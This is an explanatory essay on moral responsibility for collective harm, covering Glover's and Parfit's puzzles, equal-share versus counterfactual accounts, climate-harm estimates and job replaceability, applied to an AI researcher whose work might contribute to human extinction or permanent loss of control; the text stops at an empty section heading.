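# Individual responsibility for tiny or unnecessary contributions to a civilization-scale catastrophe

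## The question, and the ways many acts can add up to one disaster

Individual responsibility for collective harm is a problem in moral philosophy and law. It arises when many people together cause harm, and each can say that their own part was tiny or that the harm would have happened anyway. Carbon emissions and overfishing are standard examples, and work on advanced AI is a more recent one.

Consider a researcher at an AI company, one among many thousands in the industry, who makes large models train faster and who thinks this work might end in human replacement: an outcome in which AI systems take humanity's place, because people go extinct or because they lose control for good. Such researchers exist. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development might outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that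 September CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, reported one such estimate from inside the AI company Anthropic. Suppose the researcher carries on and the worst happens. How much of it does this one person answer for? (There may be nobody left to do the blaming. But the question matters beforehand too, while the researcher is still deciding whether to carry on.)

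One answer is that each person bears a fraction of the responsibility. If 50,000 people helped build the systems, each might bear a fifty-thousandth, or somewhat more or less depending on what they did. Another answer is that each person is fully responsible, just as two people who shoot a man are each guilty of a whole murder. On this view, acting with others doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility, so 50,000 people could each be wholly responsible for the same event. The remaining answer is that each person bears none, because other people would have built the same systems a little later, and a person isn't responsible for something that no choice of theirs would have changed.

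If the reasoning behind "none" works for one of the 50,000, it may well work for the rest, and then nobody is responsible for the worst event in history. Braham and van Hees, who study responsibility with formal methods, call this a responsibility void, in which several people's actions combine to produce an outcome that none of them is responsible for. They distinguish it from fragmented responsibility, where at least some of the people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. For example, an engineer might be responsible for how capable a system was, and an executive for releasing it before anyone had tested it properly.

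### Where the puzzle comes from

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover gave the puzzle its modern form in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover worries that if this excuse works, it is hard to think of an evil job it would not cover, because even a job as a hired killer would always have another applicant. Glover also noticed that people confuse the scientist's excuse, that refusing would make no difference at all, with the excuse that an act would make very little difference, which someone might give for not donating to famine relief.

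Five years later, the political scientist Dennis Thompson named the institutional version the "problem of many hands". Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government policy in so many ways that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The usual remedies were to hold the people at the top responsible, or the whole body collectively. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to assess each official's personal responsibility.

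Parfit (1984) devoted a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* to what he called mistakes in moral mathematics. He thought people reason badly about these cases because, until the twentieth century, most of them lived in small communities, where anyone who did great harm did it to somebody who would notice and resent it. "No one has a complaint against me" was a decent test of innocence. The test fails now that one person can have a minute effect on each of millions of others, because the total harm may be large even though no single victim has much to complain of. Thirty years later, Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, judged that philosophers had still not settled the matter.

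### Cause, difference, wrong and blame

Responsibility is hard to judge here partly because "responsible" covers at least four questions. Was the act a cause of the outcome? Would the outcome have been different, or less bad, without it? Was the act wrong? And how much blame does the person deserve, given what they knew, what they intended and what else they could have done? An act contributes to an outcome if it helps bring the outcome about, even if the outcome would have been just as bad without it.

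A pair of Parfit's cases shows that whether an act kills someone, whether it makes a difference to his dying, and whether it is wrong are separate questions. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this, and saves a third person in the only way possible, knowing that a side effect will be to kill the poisoned man at once and without pain. Y's act kills the man but makes no difference to whether he dies, and Parfit thinks Y ought to do it. X has not killed anyone in the ordinary sense, since the poison never had time to work, but the man would have lived without X, and Parfit calls X "the real murderer".

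In a version of the case without the third person, Y kills the poisoned man with no rescue to justify it. Y's act affects the victim exactly as before and still makes no difference to whether he dies, but Parfit now says that Y acts wrongly. Even readers who reject some of these verdicts can see that showing an act was a cause, or that it changed nothing, does not by itself settle whether it was wrong.

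Blame is a separate question from causation. A nurse who injects a drug from a mislabelled bottle may cause a death that would not otherwise have happened, yet deserve no blame if nothing about the bottle looked odd. Thompson judges officials by two criteria, one causal and one volitional (to do with the will), and pairs each with its own kind of excuse. An official who argues that the policy would have gone through anyway is offering a causal excuse. Ignorance is a volitional excuse, which an official could offer even after conceding that the policy depended entirely on them.

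The questions also arise at different times. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, asks what reason a person has, before the harm occurs, to act differently if enough people doing so would avert it but one person doing so apparently would not. On her account, the objection "it won't make a difference" is powerful here because, if things will go the same for the victims either way, holding back looks useless as a means of helping them. Blame concerns what a person has already done, and it does not obviously depend on whether acting differently would have been useful. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, accordingly treats "you had no reason to refrain" and "you cannot be to blame for the outcome" as separate arguments, each needing its own reply.

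### Four structures

Gunnemyr also points out that "it makes no difference" can mean either that the act has no effect on the outcome at all or that the outcome will occur whether or not the person acts. How true each claim is depends on how the separate acts combine, which they can do in four main ways.

In a **threshold case**, the harm occurs all at once, when the number of contributions reaches some level. For example, a car sits at the edge of a quay, directly above a boat where a family is asleep, and it takes three people to push the car over. If only two push, the family is unharmed. If exactly three push, each of them makes the whole difference, because any one of them could have saved the family by standing back. Glover's example is an election in which the rival has 1,000 votes, so a candidate loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. In a threshold case, "it made no difference" is a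 factual claim about where the total stood, and it may be false. Anybody can count three pushers, but when there are 100,000 contributors and nobody has located the threshold, a person who says in advance that their contribution will make no difference is guessing.

In a **gradual case**, the harm grows in steps that each seem too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who descend on a village at lunchtime and each take one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they want to do it again, but some of them have developed scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken more than one bean from any villager, a loss too small to notice. No bandit can claim that the outcome would have been exactly the same without him, since each plate would have held one more bean. His excuse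 is instead that a loss nobody can notice doesn't count as a loss.

That claim is harder to dismiss than it looks. Spiekermann separates the *impact* of people's acts, such as the beans taken or the volts added, from the *harm*, which is what the impact does to somebody. Every contribution raises the impact. The harm never falls as the impact rises, but it may stay level for a step, if the victim cannot feel so small a change. Spiekermann then sets out four claims, each of which has something going for it:

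- Whether an act is wrong depends only on its own consequences, while everyone else's acts stay the same.
- For an act to be wrong, those consequences must include some harm that somebody experiences, or at least the expectation of it.
- In some situations no single added contribution ever changes what anyone experiences, although all of them together do.
- Any act that contributes to the impact is wrong.

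These claims cannot all be true. The third implies that there are contributions nobody experiences, while the first two imply that those contributions are not wrong and the last implies that they are. Philosophers disagree about which claim to reject, and some deny that the situations in the third exist. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) reports their argument that in any such series some additional act must change somebody's experience, because denying this leads to a paradox. If they are right, every gradual case is a series of small thresholds, and the excuse is again a guess about where those thresholds lie. Nefsky and others are not persuaded.

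In **overdetermination**, more contributions occur together than the outcome needs, as when five people at the quay push the boat and three would have been enough to sink it. Any one of the five could have walked away and the boat would still have sunk, so the excuse is now true of each of them, even though the family would have slept undisturbed if all five had stayed at home. In Parfit's smallest example, two gunmen fire together, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. If an act can be wrong only because of its own separate effects, neither gunman did wrong, a conclusion Parfit calls absurd. The pattern is benign in his rescue cases, where five people stand on a platform to save trapped miners when four would be enough. The excuse applies only to the sinking, and an unneeded push may still have other effects. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes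 on Glover's paper, records his observation that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others work harder, while someone who doesn't vote does not.

Last, suppose that only three people push, while three more stand behind them, ready to replace anyone who backs out. This is **pre-emption**, in which one act, or one group's acts, causes the outcome, but a backup would have caused it otherwise. In Asker's harmless example, passengers keep a sinking ship afloat by bailing out the water with buckets, although infallible automatic pumps would have started just before it was too late. Their bailing helped save the ship, even though it would have been saved without them.

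On the quay, the three in front clearly did all the pushing, with the three behind them in reserve. Their excuse is a prediction about what other people would have done, so it can be wrong in ways that the five pushers' excuse cannot. The reserves might have lost heart too, or taken an hour to arrive, and by then the family might have gone ashore. Glover's weapons scientist relies on the same kind of prediction, as does an AI researcher who says that the company would fill the vacancy within a month.

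Actual disasters seldom have just one structure. AI research might build up gradually towards a threshold of dangerous capability, with several companies approaching it at once and other applicants ready to replace each employee. The contributors are also not interchangeable in the way that people pushing a car roughly are. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, adds "compound" cases, where the harm needs enough of several different kinds of factor. For AI these might be chips, money, algorithms and a decision to deploy. Kahn's larger category includes only harms that people produce without intending to act together. AI fits it awkwardly because staff within a company coordinate their work, although rival companies mostly do not.

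### Why the size of the loss matters

Most examples in this literature involve modest harms, such as a missed lunch or a slower commute, where a very small share of the total is next to nothing. In an extinction, even a very small share can be many deaths, because more than eight billion people are alive. If eight billion deaths were divided equally among 100,000 contributors, each share would be 80,000 deaths. A one ten-millionth share would still be 800 deaths.

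Glover describes an illusion that hides this. People compare what they can do with the whole problem and conclude that acting hardly matters, although in any other setting they would think it very important to save even one life. People can make the same mistake with small probabilities. Parfit grants that a one-in-a-million risk may not be worth thinking about when only one life is at stake, but a nuclear engineer who ignored a risk of that size to a million lives would be making a serious mistake.

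These sums assume that a disaster can be divided into portions, one for each contributor, which is disputed. They also fit extinction better than permanent loss of control, which might leave most people alive and has no obvious unit to count in. And they don't affect the answer "none". If a researcher's work made no difference, because others had already done enough or a replacement would have done exactly the same, then multiplying its effect by eight billion still gives zero.

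## Dividing the harm equally among the contributors

Parfit gave the name "share-of-the-total view" to the idea that if N people together cause a harm H, each is responsible for H/N. On this view, if 100,000 people together cause eight billion deaths, each is responsible for 80,000. In a weighted version for unequal contributions, someone who supplies a quantity q out of a total Q is responsible for H × q/Q. The quantity might be tonnes of carbon dioxide or, for a researcher, hours of work.

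Equal division is attractive partly because the shares add up to the total harm. If N people together cause harm H and each is responsible for H/N, every death is attributed to someone and none is counted twice. It also doesn't require guessing what other people would have done or where a threshold lies. If five people push a car off a quay when three would have been enough, none of the five individually makes a difference, but each is still responsible for a fifth of the sinking. That seems better than excusing all five, and milder than holding each responsible for all of it.

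Dividing the harm equally requires a list of contributors, which may be hard to draw up. If three people push while three more wait in reserve, it is unclear whether to divide by three or six. For an AI disaster, the list might include researchers, investors, chip designers and paying customers, and each added name makes everyone else's share smaller. But Parfit's objection would stand even if everyone agreed on the list.

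### Two rescues

Parfit tests the equal-shares view with a case about saving lives. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft, and the weight of four people standing on a platform would be just enough to raise the lift and save them all. Four people besides you are ready to go. You could join them as an unneeded fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If the credit is divided equally, joining counts as saving 100/5 = 20 lives, which is more than ten, so you should join. But then a hundred people are saved instead of 110, because the other four would have saved the miners without you.

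In a second mission, you and three others are the only people who can reach the platform, and if any of you stays away, all hundred miners die. This time your alternative is to save fifty people on your own. If the lives saved are divided equally among the rescuers, joining counts as saving only 100/4 = 25 people, so you should save the fifty instead, and fifty people live when a hundred could have.

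The view overstates your contribution in the first mission and understates it in the second, so no simple adjustment, such as always increasing the share a little, would fix it. Parfit tries also counting how your arrival changes the other rescuers' shares. In the first mission, it cuts each of the other four shares from 25 lives to 20. Subtracting those losses, 4 × 5 = 20, from your own share of 20 leaves zero, which is the right answer. In the second mission, your arrival raises each of the other three shares from zero to 25. Adding those gains, 3 × 25 = 75, to your own 25 gives 100, which is also right.

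A little algebra shows why the repair works. Suppose that n people including you achieve a benefit B(n), and that without you the others would achieve B(n − 1). Your share is B(n)/n. The others' shares come to (n − 1) × B(n)/n with you and B(n − 1) without you. So your share plus the change in theirs is

B(n)/n + (n − 1) × B(n)/n − B(n − 1) = B(n) − B(n − 1).

The division by n cancels out, leaving the difference you make to the total. Parfit concedes that this is no longer a version of the share-of-the-total view. He replaces that view with the claim that the act that benefits people most is the one whose consequence is that people benefit most. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, likewise concludes that we should compare 110 with 100 and 100 with 50, and that dividing any of these figures by the size of the group adds nothing.

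### More accomplices, smaller shares

Each mission has a counterpart in which people do harm. Suppose a blackmailer forces you either to join four people who are about to kill 100 miners, and who don't need your help, or to kill 10 other people by yourself. Your share is 20 deaths if you join and 10 if you act alone. If you want the smaller share, you will kill the 10, and 110 people will die instead of 100. Now suppose the gang has only three members and cannot kill the miners without a fourth, and your alternative is to kill 50 other people alone. Your share is 25 deaths if you join and 50 if you don't. By the same reasoning, you should join, and 100 people will die instead of 50.

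Equal shares also give wrongdoers a reason to recruit, even without a blackmailer. Suppose the family in the boat below the quay has six members. If three people push the car over, each is responsible for two deaths. If they first persuade nine friends to push with them, each of the twelve is responsible for half a death. The original three have then shed three quarters of their responsibility by corrupting nine other people, even though the whole family still drowns.

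If harm is divided equally, an AI company can reduce each employee's share by hiring more people. Suppose 50,000 people help to cause the extinction of eight billion, so that each share is 160,000 deaths. Doubling the workforce reduces each share to 80,000, although just as many people die and the work may well have gone faster. If instead one of the 50,000 resigns and the disaster still happens on the same day, that person's 160,000 deaths are divided among the remaining 49,999 people, adding about 3.2 to each share. Equal division therefore implies that the resignation slightly wrongs the remaining colleagues and helps no one else.

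A defender could reply that the view is meant only to measure blame after the event, and that nobody should decide what to do by trying to shrink their own share. This answers the blackmail cases, but it is less convincing for the twelve people on the quay. Their crime is already finished, and it is still odd that each of the first three is less to blame because they brought friends.

*A "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" for Climate Change?*, a paper on the ethics of personal emissions, cites Peter Singer's remark about "the absurdity of the view that numbers lessen obligation". In its example, a driver who leaves somebody stranded at the roadside for an afternoon acts no less badly if other drivers are stranding other people elsewhere. That is true, but each driver has a separate victim, so someone who believes in equal shares would agree that each answers for a whole ruined afternoon. The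 example does not settle how much each person answers for when many people ruin the same afternoon.

### Can several people each answer for the whole?

Under the method that replaced equal shares in the second rescue, each of the four rescuers counts as saving all hundred lives. Their credits add up to 400 lives, though only a hundred miners were in the shaft. To many people, this looks like counting the same lives four times, which was the central issue in a recent dispute about charity.

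William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading figure in effective altruism, wrote that a donor can save a life for a few thousand dollars. Wenar (2024), in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, asked whether such a donor deserves all the credit for saving, say, a Malawian boy from malaria. The people who first developed bed nets also made a difference, as did the boy's mother, who decided to trust the aid workers and use the net.

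*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post written in reply, treats this as the share-of-the-total view and rejects it. If a debater wins by two votes to one, the debater and both judges in the majority each made the whole difference to the result, without paradox. In one of the post's own cases, you can either get someone to tell his friend to pull three children out of ponds, or buy a rope from a vending machine and pull out two children yourself. You, he and his friend all contribute to the first rescue, so equal shares credit you with one life for it and two for the second, even though the first saves more lives.

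Another of the post's cases concerns who counts as a contributor. Paying a person $100 to deliver a life-saving medicine earns you half a life on equal shares, while paying a robot $100 to make the same delivery earns you a whole one. It is hard to see why that should matter to a donor. (An AI company could run the trick in reverse, and reduce its employees' shares by counting the software agents that work alongside them.)

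Wenar's question does not commit him to dividing credit equally among the contributors. Someone can deny that a donor deserves *all* the credit without holding that the donor's share is one third or one tenth. A commenter on the post argued that Wenar may have been asking how to share a fixed amount of credit fairly, which is a job for tools such as the Shapley value, whereas Parfit was asking how to choose between acts. It can be true both that the boy would have died without the donor's gift and that the donor did not save him alone.

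If each of the four rescuers reports having saved a hundred lives, the double-counting error occurs only when somebody adds up the reports. Each rescuer is describing what would have happened if that one person had stayed away, and all four give the same number because they are counting the same hundred miners. Similarly, each link in a four-link chain holds up the entire load, but there is still only one load. The double-counting objection does apply to anyone who adds such reports together, such as a foundation that totals the lives its grantees say they saved and sets its budget accordingly.

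A better objection gives each of the four rescuers the option of saving fifty people alone. If all four go their separate ways, they save 200. If each reasons that joining the mission is worth a hundred lives and going alone is worth only fifty, they all join and save a hundred. The reply in *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* is that each must ask what the others would really do. If one rescuer's withdrawal would send the other three off to save fifty people each, withdrawing is better by a hundred lives. If the other three will stand on the platform whatever happens, joining is right, since it saves a hundred people rather than fifty. (The post gives these last figures as 200 and 100, but the case as described yields half that.)

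The post concludes too quickly that every apparent counterexample can be explained away like this. If all four are going to stand on the platform no matter what, each does the best they can given what the others do, but a hundred people still die whom the four could have saved. Parfit saw this and added that people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better and, if they can, persuade the group to do it.

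The credits can also add up to too little. When five people stand on Parfit's platform and four would be enough, each makes no difference, so their credits total zero even though together they save a hundred people. For harm, a total that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high. If every contributor is necessary, each can be held responsible for the whole disaster, but adding one more leaves nobody responsible for any of it. Equal shares don't change so abruptly, which helps explain why people keep returning to them even after hearing the arguments against them.

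### Bills and averages

For some purposes, the shares must add up to the total. If a court awards the victims of a polluted river $10 million, they should receive $10 million, however many factories were each necessary for the damage. Equal or proportional division is a natural way to split the bill, and the market-share liability that some courts impose on manufacturers works roughly like this. Blame, however, has no fixed total, so blaming one conspirator completely doesn't reduce how much the others can be blamed.

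A share can also serve as an average, which is sometimes close to the difference that one person makes. If harm is proportional to the total quantity people contribute, so that H = kQ for some constant k, then someone who contributes q has a weighted share of kQ × q/Q = kq. This is exactly how much less harm there would have been without that contribution. The less linear the relation between quantity and harm, the less reliable the average is as an estimate of what any one person changed.

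### One person's share of climate harm

Climate change is the case where people have tried hardest to quantify an individual's share of the harm. The philosopher John Nolt published the first such estimate in 2011, and *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (Kawall 2011) sets out his method. Nolt estimated that an average American born in 1960 accounts for about one two-billionth of the greenhouse gases contributing to climate change by 2040. He supposed that climate change would cause two billion people to suffer or die over the next thousand years. On these figures, the average American is responsible for the suffering or death of one person, or of more if climate change harms more than two billion people.

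Kawall objects that this treats unlike things as equal. In his example, an evil genius makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing the dose equally among two billion people. On Nolt's arithmetic, the second option also amounts to one death, but probably nobody would be hurt. Kawall admits that the analogy is imperfect, since emissions do their harm in combination with everybody else's. A trace of poison that does nothing to a healthy person might harm someone who has already swallowed nearly a lethal dose from other sources. We therefore need to know how much harm an extra tonne of emissions does on top of all the rest.

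Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks that in the case of climate, the harm one person does is close to the average. In *A Reply To My Critics* he argues that the harm from cumulative emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity, so each person's emissions do harm. *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* similarly uses Nolt's average as a stand-in for the expected extra harm, though it calls it "untenable" to settle responsibility by dividing a total harm among its parts. By this estimate, a 25-mile Sunday drive, which emits about 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, does about six person-hours of serious harm. The paper grants that this method would fail if a catastrophe were coming regardless of what anyone did.

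Later work estimates the extra harm directly, by adding a tonne of carbon dioxide to a model of the climate and economy and counting the additional deaths. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates 0.000226 deaths per tonne emitted in 2020. At that rate, an average American's lifetime emissions of 1,276 tonnes would cause 0.29 deaths by 2100, compared with 0.08 for an average person worldwide and 0.03 for an average Indian. The range is wide, and at its low end an extra tonne slightly reduces deaths. But the count includes only deaths directly due to temperature, and State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site, notes that it leaves out storms, floods, crop failures, disease and war.

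*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) used a newer model that runs to 2300 and found that the lifetime emissions of 5.7 average Americans cause one death, or about 0.18 deaths each. That assumes people become less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer. If they don't, the figure is half a death each. *How much harm does each of us do?* (Broome, 2021) counted lost years of life instead. It tentatively estimated that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, but by only about half a year if the response is moderately strong.

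These later figures are mostly lower than Nolt's, but they don't measure quite the same thing, since Nolt counted severe suffering as well as death, and over a thousand years. The figures also don't determine what anyone owes. Marshall Burke and colleagues have calculated that one long-haul flight a year over the past decade will do about $25,000 of damage by 2100, but according to Nature Asia's *Economics* (2026), a press release on their study, they regard compensation as a separate moral and legal question.

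All of this depends on features of carbon emissions that AI research lacks. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, and across a wide range of emissions, more tonnes do more damage. Nobody has a comparable unit for work on AI, and extinction may come all at once or not at all. If so, eight billion deaths divided among 100,000 contributors still averages 80,000 each, but any one contributor's choice would change the toll either by eight billion or, far more probably, by nothing.

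## Asking what would have happened without the contribution

One person's choice may have changed the death toll by eight billion, by nothing or by something in between, depending on what would have happened if that person had chosen differently. In the usual counterfactual test, we remove the act, keep everything before it the same, and work out what would have followed, including how other people would have reacted. We then compare that with what actually happened. If a motorist kills a cyclist who would otherwise have got home safely, the motorist's driving made the difference between life and death.

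Most mistakes happen in the middle two steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the best-known theory of this kind is the American philosopher David Lewis's, published in 1973. To work out what would have happened without an act, Lewis changes the actual world as little as possible and normally keeps the past fixed until just before the act. Suppose a researcher argues: "I would have resigned only if the company had been falling apart, and a company in that state would never have built anything dangerous, so everything depended on my staying." The researcher is imagining an earlier collapse that the resignation would not have caused. The right comparison is with the same company on the same morning, without the researcher. Later events can differ. For example, a manager may advertise the job, or a colleague may lose heart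 and resign too.

### Two shooters, and a shooter with a reserve

The test breaks down for Parfit's two gunmen, who fire together when either bullet would have been enough. Remove one shot and the man dies of the other, so neither gunman made a difference, and yet they killed him. He lives only if we remove both shots. (Parfit's answer was to judge the two acts as a set.)

One way to save the test is to describe the outcome more finely. A death from two bullets is not quite the same event as a death from one, so each shooter changed something. Lewis rejected this approach because it produces far too many causes. If a poison works more slowly and painfully on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects the time and manner of his death, so eating dinner would count as one of its causes. The finer description is also morally irrelevant, since nobody's complaint against the shooters is that the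 man had two wounds instead of one.

Now suppose that two assassins, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim, A fires and hits, and B, seeing this, holds fire. If A had not fired, B would have, so A made no more difference to whether the dictator died than either of the two shooters did in the earlier case. But here it is clear that A killed him.

Philosophers treat the cases differently because only the second is asymmetric. A completed the attempt and the victim died, while B never fired. When two bullets arrive together, both attempts are completed and nothing singles out either as the cause. Lewis thought that a theory of causation had to give the right answer about the assassins, but he didn't test theories on cases like the two bullets, because he thought people have no clear judgement about what caused the death in them.

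His solution was to apply the test in stages. By the time A's bullet is in the air, B has already decided not to fire, so without that bullet the dictator would have lived. If A hadn't taken aim, that bullet wouldn't have been in the air. Each event in this chain depends on the one before, even though the death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, and no such chain connects B to the death.

The solution fails if the backup is already on its way. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. If Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-flight, Billy's would still have broken the bottle, so no chain of dependence connects Suzy's throw to the breakage, although she plainly broke it. Lewis revised his theory more than once to deal with cases like this.

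### "If I don't, someone else will"

When the backup is another job applicant, pre-emption becomes the excuse Glover examined, that someone else would do the work anyway. AI researchers offer it too, and experimenters have tested how it affects people's behaviour. Besides the weapons scientist, Glover discusses British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid, which people defended by saying that another country would sell the weapons if Britain didn't. He thinks the excuse is very hard to fault, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, and he tries several replies.

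The most familiar is "What if everyone did that?" Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how we describe "that". If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But this scientist is taking a job that somebody equally qualified would otherwise take, and if everyone in exactly that position did the same, the world would have about as many chemical weapons as it would have had anyway. Once the description is full enough, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one person. Using a vaguer description that ignores what other people will do can lead to disaster. A country in a nuclear standoff might conclude that it ought to disarm, even if it would be the only one and its rivals would then destroy it.

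Glover thinks side effects are a more promising reason to refuse the job. A scientist who refuses might do something useful instead, whereas the rival applicant probably isn't choosing work for its usefulness. Taking the job also makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who trust the scientist. If the rival doesn't get the job, he will probably only complain about the shortage of scientific posts, but a scientist who refuses on principle may slightly improve the moral climate, and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers taking the job and working as slowly as possible, but he objects that this means living a lie every day, and he doubts that people can keep such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

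Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. In a run on a currency, each sale lowers confidence and so leads to more sales. Resignations could conceivably spread in the same way, though Glover warns that people can seldom tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go.

Even so, refusing to contribute may not be better. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. One reason for the scientist to refuse anyway is what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that people who live by this principle keep their own hands clean while others suffer the consequences. He tests it on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which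 soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller will shoot the other one. Glover can admire a traveller who cannot bring himself to do it, but doesn't think this shows that refusing is right.

The traveller's position differs from the scientist's because shooting would save nineteen people, while taking the job would save nobody. The case shows that following the principle can mean letting many people die. A person could reject it there and still think it a good reason to turn down weapons work when refusing leaves the victims no worse off. Glover concludes that we should accept the excuse when there are no relevant side effects. He adds that it may sometimes be best not to publicise this, since people would stretch the excuse to suit themselves.

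### How much of the work does a replacement do?

Glover's scientist knows that someone just as good will take the job. Most employees can only guess. Suppose that an employee who leaves would have done one unit of work. With probability r the employer finds a replacement, who does a fraction q of that amount. Otherwise the job stays empty. On average the employer gets back

r × q + (1 − r) × 0 = rq,

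so the net loss is 1 − rq. If r = 0.9 and q = 0.95, then rq = 0.855 and the loss is 14.5%. In other words, someone who has a nine-in-ten chance of being replaced, by a person almost as productive, still takes away about a seventh of their work by leaving. With r at 0.9, the replacement would have to be about 11% more productive than the leaver for the loss to disappear. If the replacement is better still, leaving speeds the work up.

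The formula covers only one job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a worker and the replacement because the replacement usually leaves another job, which somebody else then fills, and so on down a chain. If an AI company replaces a researcher with one from a rival, it may lose almost nothing while the rival loses a good deal. If any of the companies might cause the catastrophe, the relevant loss is the work lost across the whole industry, which depends partly on whether the person at the end of the chain would otherwise have worked in AI.

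Replacement also matters to people who want to do good through their careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), MacAskill argues that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, and that this is often the dominant consideration in choosing a career. A critic on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog reports his argument that, since somebody will take a Wall Street job anyway, it had better be an altruist who will give away much of the salary. The critic replies that everyone in mortgage securitisation together could not undo the harm they caused, even by donating all they had ever earned. This may be true, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, whose argument was about adding one altruist to an industry that would have been just as large without that person.

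The careers organisation 80,000 Hours at first promoted the replacement argument but later had doubts about how people were using it. The original example was a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations but whose true impact is smaller, because another surgeon would have done many of them. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns that nobody should be confident of having little impact without a much more detailed analysis, and points out that people who are especially well suited to a job are probably hard to replace. 80,000 Hours still thinks the argument is good, but objects to people using it to ignore the direct harm a job does.

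*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) examined how easily firms replace people by studying about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at small German firms and comparing each firm with a similar one where nobody had died. The study used deaths because resignations often have causes, such as a failing business, that affect the firm in other ways. Surviving colleagues' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and they became more likely to stay, as one would expect if the firm needed them more. If firms could replace people without cost or delay, a death should have no effect on colleagues' pay. The gains went mainly to colleagues in the same occupation. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, people in other occupations at the firm earned less than they otherwise would have, perhaps because their work had depended on the person who died.

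Jäger and colleagues estimate from these changes in pay that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary, and more where few people in the area have the right skills. Surveys of employers usually put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay. The larger figures depend on a model of how firms set wages, but they include costs that the surveys leave out, such as paying colleagues more to stay and losing someone who knew the firm well.

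That is good evidence that replacing a worker is costly, but we can't get r or q from it. The researchers had no suitable data on revenue or productivity. They cite an earlier study by Adam Isen, which found that a firm's revenue fell by more than its labour costs after a worker died. This suggests that hiring did not fully make up for the lost work. The German firms had at most 30 full-time employees. The workers who died were 46 years old on average and had typically completed an apprenticeship, and 86% were men. A specialist at an AI company may be much harder to replace than a machinist at a small firm. But the company may also have many applicants and enough money to absorb a cost of two or three years' salary without its research falling behind. The 14.5% is therefore only an illustration, and the figures for a new graduate and for the inventor of a key training method could be far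 apart, one on each side of it.

### Whether, when and how bad

Saying that an outcome "would have happened anyway" leaves out when it would have happened. Every murder victim would have died eventually, but that doesn't excuse the murderer. Murder is usually terrible because it takes decades of life from someone. If the victim had only minutes left, as in Parfit's poison case, the killer takes much less. So the comparison has to include when the outcome happens and how bad it is, as well as whether it happens.

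Changing when an event happens may not be the same as causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Few people would say that the rain caused the fire, but it did cause the delay. David Lewis's last theory tied causation to whether, when and how one event depends on another, and critics complained that it made the rain a cause of the fire. The critics may be right about the word "cause", but the delay still matters because it gives anyone living in the forest an extra month to leave.

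A resignation could likewise delay a catastrophe without preventing it. Suppose that 50,000 equally productive people would take ten years to build the system that ends humanity, that progress is proportional to the work they do, and that one of them leaves at the start, with a net loss of 14.5% of one person's work. The total falls by 0.145/50,000, or about three parts in a million, so the catastrophe happens about 15 minutes later. With eight billion people alive, that adds up to roughly 230,000 years of life. (Whether 15 minutes each should add up in this way is another matter.)

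This calculation rests on assumptions that may not hold. If the project's speed depends on the supply of chips, for example, losing one researcher may not delay it at all. And if the technology turns out well, the same 15 minutes delays its benefits. Even so, the example shows how leaving can make a difference even when the disaster was coming anyway.

Withdrawing can also change how severe the harm is, sometimes for the worse. If a careful engineer resigns and a reckless one takes over, the work may go at the same speed but become more dangerous. In Williams's story of George, a chemist who gets the same kind of offer as Glover's scientist, the rival applicant might push the research further than George would. A company can similarly argue that it should stay in the race because its rivals are less careful. Claiming to make things better requires more evidence than claiming to make no difference,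 because the company has to judge which competitor is safer and whether one more makes all of them hurry.

### When replacement is certain

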